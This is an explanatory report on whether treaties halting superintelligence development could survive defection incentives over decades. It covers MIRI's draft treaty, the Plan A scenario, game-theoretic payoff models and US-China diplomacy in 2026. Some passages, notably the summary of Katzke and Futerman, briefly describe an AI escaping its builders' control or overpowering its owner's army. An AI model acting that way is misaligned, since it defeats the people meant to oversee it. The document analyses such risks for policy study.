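# Defection incentives and the stability of AI restraint treaties over generations

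## What a decades-long AI treaty would ask of states

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think that building it with anything like present methods could cause human extinction. They want governments to agree by treaty not to build it until scientists know how to control such systems, which might take decades. The treaty would have to last through many changes of government in every country capable of breaking it, and a single successful breach could end it permanently. A state that secretly built a superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to punish if it could control the system, or might cause human extinction if it could not.

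No treaty of this kind exists, so any judgement about how long one would last has to rely on models, proposals and the record of treaties on other subjects. In this debate, a halt is an agreed stop, of any planned length, to work that makes the most advanced AI more capable. Defection means breaking the treaty's limits, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage. A state that withdraws by the treaty's own procedure exits rather than defects. People worry most about breakout, a defection that gives the defector a decisive lead before others can respond.

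### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of a small Executive Council. The central rule limits training, the computation that produces an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, license and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025. People could go on using existing models.

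To verify compliance, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft also bans research into better training algorithms, since these would let a cheater do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them. The coalition would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project by other means.

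The draft agreement has no end date, and its restrictions would last until the dangers had passed, "potentially decades". One suggested test of whether they have passed is a years-long record of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough, and they note that leaders could shorten a long halt later. They acknowledge that the agreement might fail because of countries outside it or secret projects by states inside it, and that the political will to sign it does not yet exist.

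MIRI's wider idea is less detailed and covers a longer period. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a worldwide halt in stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, then pause for months to years and use that time to prepare a moratorium lasting "years or longer". For now, they ask only for the capacity to stop, which they call an Off Switch. It consists of the laws, institutions and monitoring that governments would need to carry out a halt if leaders wanted one. They largely leave open how development would restart, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their favoured option.

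Plan A, from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, is much shorter. The group's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, move their chips into data centres that each side can audit, and stop new training for a time. They then resume under a shared ceiling on capability, which both raise at the same rate. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, they pause and use those systems, under guard, to work on alignment. Progress toward superintelligence resumes in 2040.

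Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the biggest risk of going slowly is that the deal falls apart, as nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran did. States could also cheat. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state training AI on the hidden 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until a university-sized computer could do what once took a city-sized data centre. Each of these risks limits the time signatories can safely wait to a decade or a few decades.

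The AI Futures Project takes a longer stop, which it calls Plan S, seriously. The project, quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, says that readers should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and see little safety benefit in more capable AI early on. It guesses that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. MIRI's researchers and the AI Futures Project share most of their fears about superintelligence, and much of their disagreement is about how stable a treaty would be. Neither group has much evidence to base that forecast on. Plan A also gets some of its stability by assumption. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario has America making only good choices throughout, which a treaty meant to outlast several presidents can't count on.

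Nobody in this debate wants a permanent halt. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that it cannot, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or a rogue actor would get round the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity should not stay at its present level for ever, so a halt needs a way to end. They propose using the decades it provides to make some humans far more intelligent through biotechnology, and letting those people solve the problem. A Plan A co-author, replying to readers under the AI Futures Project's announcement, was less hopeful and wondered whether enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster. The choice of exit affects stability because it determines how long the halt must last. Waiting for a generation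 of gifted children to grow up and do research would take much longer than the eleven years between Plan A's agreement and its restart.

### The payoffs

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can compactly describe a state's temptation to break such a treaty. If two states can each comply or defect, there are four possible outcomes. The table assigns a letter to what the first state gets from each.

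| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | C: mutual compliance | S: held back while the rival pulls ahead |
| **State defects** | T: pulls ahead alone | R: mutual race |

The state's choice depends on how it ranks the four outcomes. Suppose T is worth 4, C is 3, R is 2 and S is 0. If the rival complies, the state gets 4 by defecting and 3 by complying. If the rival defects, the state gets 2 by defecting and 0 by complying. The state therefore does better by defecting whatever the rival does. If the rival has the same ranking, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both defect and get 2 although both would get 3 by complying.

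If the top two numbers are swapped, C is worth 4 and T is worth 3. A state then does best by complying if its rival complies, and by defecting if its rival defects. This is the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. In this game, a state defects out of fear that its rival will. With these numbers, it should comply only if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above two in three.

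An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A prisoner's dilemma played once has a single equilibrium, in which both sides race. A stag hunt has two stable equilibria, one in which both sides comply and one in which both race, and an unstable third in which both choose at random. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

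Whether the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how leaders rank winning the race alone (T) against mutual restraint (C). Scher and colleagues call the present race a collective action problem and cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. His reasoning shows only that racing alongside others (R) beats restraining alone (S), which is true in both games. A leader who expects any superintelligence to escape control sees winning alone as a catastrophe and ranks T below C, while one who trusts the country's own engineers to control it may rank T above everything else. If only one of two governments ranks T above C, that government defects in a single play of the game, and the other, expecting this, does better to defect as well, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

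No higher authority can compel the United States or China to keep its word, so a treaty between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it given what the other will do. In a stag hunt, good inspection may be enough, because it gives each side confidence that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty has to change the payoffs, for example with sanctions that reduce T, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies, or it has to rely on repeated dealings. States that deal with each other year after year can punish cheating later, and that threat can hold them to a bargain they would break in a single play, provided they care enough about the future and catch cheating soon enough. Breakout undermines the threat, because a state that has won outright no longer has to fear punishment.

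Even with inspections, some doubt remains about whether other states are complying. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that someone else's covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government with no ambition to win might still break the treaty to avoid someone else building superintelligence first.

### From five years to fifty

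A five-year treaty mostly binds the people who signed it, but a fifty-year treaty runs through at least twelve American presidential elections, and by the end hardly anyone who negotiated it is still in office. Their successors will deal with the burdens of compliance every day, but will have only read about the danger that frightened the signatories.

The balance of power also changes over decades. In 1976 China was poor and the United States negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union, so a two-power treaty drafted then would have named the wrong second power for 2026. MIRI's draft allows for some of this by letting the Executive Council grow. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt on everyone else, the next country would catch up with today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years, so the treaty would have to deal with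 third parties long before its fiftieth year.

Technological change is the easiest kind to quantify. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capility falls by a factor of three each year. Their proposed agreement bans training from 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors it from 10²², a hundredfold gap. At the historical rate, a model that needs a banned run today could be trained below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years, which is why the agreement also controls research. Those controls need only slow the trend considerably to work for five years, but to work for fifty they must nearly stop it, because even efficiency gains of 10% a year would close the gap in about 48 years. The coalition could lower its thresholds, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under inspection, and Scher and colleagues doubt that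 anyone could or should monitor consumer machines. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of normal progress.

Small yearly risks add up as well. Suppose the chance of a fatal breach is 1% every year, independent of earlier years. The treaty then has a 95% chance of surviving five years and a 61% chance of surviving fifty. At 2% a year, the figures are 90% and 36%. Real treaties do not fail at a constant rate, and nobody knows the rate for this one, but a yearly risk that seems tolerable to the government that signs may be too high for a treaty meant to last generations.

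A halt could also become easier to sustain over time. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices built into the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and more freedom to use the chips safely. Progress on alignment, if it came, would bring the restrictions closer to ending. Fifty years of compliance might also build some trust between rivals. Much of the disagreement between the MIRI and Plan A researchers is about whether such gains would arrive faster than the halt erodes.

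### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China now talk about AI regularly but have not agreed to anything that would slow its development. In official texts, the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so an SI agreement is not specifically about superintelligence.

Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's account are nearly identical in the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the Chinese account uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI". The White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).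 Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (November 2026).

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps Cold War rivals took to avoid accidental escalation, rather than arms control. The arrangements restrain neither country's AI development and include no verification or enforcement. Experts from the two countries also meet privately at think tanks and universities to discuss the shared dangers, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*.

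Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military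 AI*.

So no published text limits what either country may build. Both governments are in the table's lower right-hand cell, and nothing they have signed changes the payoffs. Supporters of a treaty can take some comfort, since Scher and colleagues propose starting with such confidence-building and transparency measures and adding binding limits later. The next chance comes in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, though the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

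## When defecting first pays

A state inside a halt can compare its payoff from complying (C) with its expected payoff from breaking the treaty before its rival does (T). Several researchers have assigned numbers to these payoffs. Some conclude that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, in which a well-inspected treaty could hold, and others that it is a prisoner's dilemma or something worse. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of winning, the danger of racing and the rival's behaviour.

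### A condition for compliance

In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model two powers that have signed an agreement on AI. Each can keep the rules or secretly break them. If one catches the other cheating, it drops the rules too, and an unrestricted race follows. The race ends in catastrophe for both sides or victory for one.

Set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and measure everything else against it. Let w be the value of winning, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first defector wins if it doesn't. Aarne and Petrie count catastrophe and defeat alike as 0. A defector therefore gains only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has a chance of 1 − d, and the defector then wins, which has a chance of p. Its expected payoff is

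T = w × (1 − d) × p

and it does better to comply as long as T is below 1.

In the worked example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so cheating makes sense only if a government thinks its chance of winning, p, is above 1/1.35, or about 0.74.

With these numbers, the same treaty can be a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much a secret head start helps. Suppose it gives the defector a 70% chance of winning, and an open race would be even. Cheating is then worth 0.95, complying together 1, racing together 0.68 and being cheated 0.41, which makes a stag hunt. If the head start gives an 80% chance, cheating is worth 1.08, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. How soon the other side notices matters most here. Immediate detection would leave the defector's chance near 50%, and Aarne and Petrie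 think it plausible that inspection through the chips themselves could keep it below 74%, the point above which cheating is worth more than complying together.

The inputs are admittedly rough. If states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount, winning would be worth between 2 and 10. If they cared only about keeping what they have, it would be worth little more than 1. The figure of 1.5 is a compromise. The estimate of catastrophe risk starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. It also assumes that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that.

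Even a defector certain to win does worse by cheating if the risk of catastrophe, d, exceeds 1 − 1/w, where w is the value of winning. If w is 1.5, the threshold is one third. (Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/w, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/w.) They regard deterring a certain winner in this way as unrealistic, because a defector with a very large lead could give up some of it to improve safety and reduce the risk.

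### If a state can survive losing

Scoring defeat as 0 treats conquest by a rival as equal to extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. A state that expects to survive defeat has less to fear if cheating fails, so cheating is more attractive to it.

If defeat is worth l, the defector's expected payoff becomes (1 − d) × [p × w + (1 − p) × l], and compliance holds as long as

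p < (1/(1 − d) − l) / (w − l).

If l is 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same, the limit on p falls from 0.74 to about 0.68. The table gives the limit for some other values.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Limit on p if losing is worth 0 | Limit on p if losing is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
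| 5 | 10% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The value of winning matters more than the assumption about losing. When the limit falls below 0.5, even instant detection can't protect the treaty, because a defector caught on its first day still has an even chance of winning the race that follows. Both sides would then rather race than comply, and neither would have a reason to sign.

A state that is already ahead starts with a higher chance of winning, p. If p were 80% and the state valued victory at 1.5 and compliance at 1, it would stay out of the treaty unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer the leader concessions, which would raise the value of compliance above 1.

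### Leaders and laggards

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build the difference between leader and laggard into the model itself. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their game, each of two states chooses once between racing and pausing, and four variables determine which is better:

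- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is the harm from a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the stronger side wins.

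A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, while a state that pauses and wins has none. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues report that median estimates of the chance of extinction are around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale.

The game between the two states has four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both pause because each fears catastrophe more than defeat. In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable. Trust is a stag hunt, in which each state will pause only if it expects the other to pause too. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

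The table shows how great the harm from uncontrolled AI has to be for each outcome, according to the paper's formulas, when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). In the last column, the leader has an advantage of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal rivals | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
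| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Rivals have more reason to race when they are nearly equal, because cutting corners on safety makes the most difference in a close contest. If one of two equal rivals races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. A leader with an 88% chance can raise it only to 97%, and doing so brings a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. Mutual racing therefore remains stable between equals until a catastrophe would be 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. When one side is well ahead, it remains stable only until that ratio reaches 1.4.

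The laggard in that second case has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. Suppose uncontrolled AI is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Racing then raises the laggard's expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader knows this but still does better to pause, because it will probably win anyway and its own haste would add most of the danger. Its expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it joins the race. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) describes a similar problem in diplomacy, where China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second.

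An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology is, since both powers could then get the technology at about the same time and keep the present balance. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once the modeled harm from a catastrophe exceeds 1.6, whereas a laggard well behind will not join one until it exceeds 3.6. Parity makes a truce easier to keep once both sides trust it, even though it also makes a race harder to leave once both are in it.

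Rivals can pause more readily if the winner does not take everything. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the point at which equal rivals can both pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum as challenging the assumption that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. Greater uncertainty also helps. When it doubles, the point at which equal rivals each pause, whatever the other does, falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, and the variable only weakens the effect of being ahead on the chance of winning.

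The model's "pause" also differs from the treaty MIRI proposes. A state that pauses in the model keeps competing, slowly and with perfect safety, so a laggard that pauses has in effect agreed to lose. Under a ban on building superintelligence, nobody wins while the ban lasts. The laggard may therefore be more tempted to defect in the model than under a full halt, though a halt that kept it behind for decades could restore some of that temptation.

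### The case for a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. These people believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not counter, and that governments understand this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these beliefs, but argue that anyone who holds them should expect three disasters.

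The first risk is war. A nuclear-armed rival that saw a decisive American advantage coming would have a reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The second is loss of control. A project could pull decisively ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, which is also when the AI would be hardest to control, and an AI able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's army. The third is that whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of the country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to defend.

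A state that took all this seriously would see little value in winning the race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the point with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the rival builds. With those numbers, a state should comply if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that even very imperfect inspection could be good enough, and that a treaty might need little enforcement.

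In a much less comforting example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and gives itself a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It builds, because the 10% risk of losing control is smaller than the 20% risk of a Chinese project. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. The required confidence in the rival has risen from 11% to 90%, mainly because in the second example a controlled victory is as good as peace. The third disaster may also matter less to decision-makers than Katzke and Futerman suppose, since a leader might expect to be the one holding the power.

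*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a single ratio to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. It assumes that a state building alone is sure to finish first. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if the risk of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is how much better winning is than the status quo and D is how much worse catastrophe is. Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

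The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a treaty would make sense only if the risk of catastrophe were well above 50%, since a state whose rival secretly built a well-behaved superintelligence would have no way to retaliate. The essay points out that the crossover formula doesn't include how bad losing is. This is because a lone builder in this model can't lose, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's model the victim responds and may win. How bad losing is does affect how much trust a stag hunt requires. For example, the risk of catastrophe might be 20%, and catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should then comply when it sees more than a 44% chance that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71%. The loss Ash worries about therefore makes the treaty more fragile, without turning the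 stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Readers of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* questioned W, the other half of the ratio. One observed that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might think winning quickly would let them live more or less for ever, which would make W very large.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both games from one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND. The model assumes that one of two countries is certain to build AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks, and that each chooses a careful or an accelerated path. Suppose accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Acceleration is then worth 20% of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If that gain outweighs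 the added danger to both countries from a riskier AI, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it doesn't, mutual caution is stable.

Other writers have taken sides in less detail. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security in November, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI competition to a stag hunt in *Fortune*, but they mean AI policy and trade generally, where the benefits of cooperating include avoiding accidental escalation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single-play prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that game, cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

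### The suicide region

In Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, and making the catastrophe more severe does not slow them down.

Tan compares being the first state to deploy a very powerful AI with being the second. The first state spends resources on deployment and, if the AI is safe, takes the prize, while the second gets little or nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth 10, deployment takes resources worth 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. Going first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13, and going second is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. A state that has to be first or second will therefore deploy first, even though it expects to lose 13.

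The possible catastrophe takes 20 off both figures, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the figures would be −193 and −200, and the state would still deploy. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The suicide region is the range of prizes large enough to make going first better than going second, but too small to make deployment worth its risks. With these numbers, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. With a loss of 1,000, it would extend to 251.25, so a worse catastrophe creates more situations in which states knowingly make a bad bet.

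The incentive to defect is stronger when a state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the difference between the two states' chances of building a safe AI, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do. If the difference is five percentage points and the harm is 100, the premium is 5. If the harm is 1,000, the premium is 50. So the governments most afraid of AI may hurry the most, provided they trust themselves more than the other side.

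### What a state expects if it holds back

Katzke and Futerman agree with Tan that racing could be ruinous and that a state should race if its rival is certain to. They disagree about what happens if a state holds back. In the stag-hunt models, the rival may hold back as well, and then nobody builds the dangerous system. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so a state that holds back gives up the prize without preventing the catastrophe. According to Tan, the model of Abraham and colleagues describes a choice made before the race begins, while Tan's starts with the race already under way and takes the opponent's acceleration as the default.

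Adding the missing outcome to Tan's numbers tests how much depends on this. In that outcome, neither state deploys and each gets 0. Deploying alone is still worth −13 and holding back alone −20. If both race with equal chances, each expects −16.5. From best to worst, the outcomes are now mutual restraint, deploying alone, a mutual race, and holding back alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. It is a stag hunt throughout the suicide region, because that region consists of exactly those cases where going first is better than going second but worse than neither state deploying.

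The effect of a worse catastrophe is also reversed, giving a state more reason to hold back. If the catastrophe means a loss of 100, a state should hold back when it sees more than a 21% chance that its rival will too. If the loss is 1,000, a 2% chance is enough. The shared danger is irrelevant to a state's decision only if the state is sure it can't prevent it.

Tan's model describes two states that have given up on cooperating with each other well, but it can't show that states will inevitably give up. Tan nevertheless concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This objection holds only if a government's estimate of w is high enough, or its estimate of the danger low enough, to put T above C. No model can determine whether the American or Chinese government's estimates meet that condition.

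Tan allows that inspection could calm the race. If monitoring reliably showed that the rival was years from being able to deploy, a state could stop worrying about being second and wait until deployment was worth the risk. But as one side approached success, the same inspectors would be telling the laggard that it was about to lose, and Tan expects that it might deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defence.

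## Whether the reward for defecting grows as others comply

Most models of an AI treaty have two players, but a worldwide halt would bind every state that might build a superintelligence. As more of them complied, a government thinking of cheating would have fewer rivals to beat, which would make cheating more attractive, but it would also face more governments with a reason to stop it.

A lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, whether or not they helped reduce it. If nine of ten racing states stop, the tenth becomes safer too. But supremacy, the power a state would have if it alone controlled a superintelligence, can belong to only one state, so each rival that drops out improves the chances of those still racing. A lone defector enjoys the safety that other states' restraint provides and has no competition for supremacy.

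In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any country that understood the danger would see no prize to compete for, and would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. They concede that a reckless government might defect if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. To such a government, the number of other countries complying matters a great deal.

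### Schelling's diagrams

Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) studies choices whose payoff depends on how many other people make them. The title refers to hockey players who went without helmets because other players did, though one said nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

Schelling draws two lines on a graph. The horizontal axis gives the number of other people who show restraint. One line gives the payoff to a person who also shows restraint, and the other the payoff to a person who doesn't. The gap between the lines is the reward for defecting. To keep the diagrams simple, Schelling assumes that everyone is in the same position and that payoffs depend only on how many people show restraint.

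In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, a defector always does better than a cooperator, but both do better as more players show restraint. The gap between them can widen or narrow as restraint spreads. It widens in whaling, because the more other boats limit their catch, the more whales remain for a boat that ignores the limit. It narrows when people fund a lighthouse together, because each new contributor reduces everyone's share of the cost. When the gap widens, the penalty needed to deter defection grows with the membership.

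The two cases also differ in how much harm outsiders do. A few shipowners can pay for a lighthouse and profit from it however many others use the light for free. But if enough boats hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back won't be better off for it, however many of them there are. A halt on AI resembles whaling because a single uncontrolled project could undo everyone else's restraint. Scher and colleagues warn that if only cautious states stop, the others will carry on, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

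The payoff lines for restraint and defection can also cross, so that restraint becomes the better choice once enough others show it. This is a stag hunt with many players. People can get stuck where nobody shows restraint, each waiting for enough others to go first, but once enough people do show it, nobody needs to force them to continue. Schelling's example is carrying a visible weapon, which a person might want to do only if others are armed, and he asks in a footnote whether the same is true of nations and nuclear weapons. If weapons are hidden, though, nobody knows how many others are armed, and the payoffs may change so that being armed is always better. Schelling suggests that reliable weapons checks could help even where a ban was impossible.

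### Barrett's small coalitions

Economists have studied this problem most closely in environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models to study which agreements would hold without outside enforcement. In one, countries choose whether to sign, and the number of signatories affects what every country does. In the other, countries deal with each other indefinitely, and a punishment for cheating is credible only if the punishers would not rather call it off. In both models, agreements do little better than no cooperation when many countries share the resource. If every country cooperates, each can gain by free-riding on the rest.

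A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and that cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country that considers only its own benefit cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. Coalition members also count the benefit to each other, so in a coalition of size s each member cuts s units. A member that leaves saves (s² − 1)/2 in costs but loses the benefit of 2(s − 1) units of cuts, half of them its own and half from the remaining members, who each cut one unit less.

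The net gain from leaving is therefore (s − 1)(s − 3)/2, which is 0 in a coalition of three, 1.5 in a coalition of four and 31.5 in a coalition of ten. Three is the largest coalition that no member wants to leave, whether the world has ten countries or a hundred.

An AI treaty would start with an advantage here, since few countries can now build the most advanced systems. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. But over several decades, cheaper chips and better algorithms could let many more states build advanced systems, which would bring the treaty closer to Barrett's case.

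Free-riding also works differently. A country that leaves a pollution treaty hopes the others will keep cutting, because the more they cut, the more it gains. A state that breaks an AI treaty to win supremacy needs the other states not to race, and if none do, its advantage is the same whether nine states are complying or ninety. The additional states can change only its chance of getting away with it.

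In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that the parties to a climate treaty have to enforce both participation and compliance. He also argues that strong trade restrictions may not be credible, although the ozone treaty did include trade penalties. A government deciding whether to defect would have to judge whether the others would carry out their threats.

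### Hidden bombs in a disarmed world

The closest precedent is the debate about abolishing nuclear weapons. A few hidden bombs could add far more to a country's power when its rivals have none than when they have thousands. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, written when the world had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, rejected any form of disarmament that would give an "extraordinary advantage" to those who kept some back.

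Schelling wrote about deterrence under total disarmament in 1962 and was still worried about it in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), where he argued that governments could give up their bombs but not the ability to make them. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but a country that had built them before might need only weeks. Enough plutonium for one bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of a refrigerator, and Schelling thought the only risk in hiding it would be a whistle-blower. A responsible government would therefore make sure it had some available, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

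When war threatened, the disarmed states would all race to rearm. The winner could bomb its rivals' weapons laboratories, or threaten to bomb them unless they let its inspectors in. In Schelling's words, "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". This is the clearest form of the argument that the reward for defecting grows as others comply, since the first few bombs are decisive only because everyone else has disarmed.

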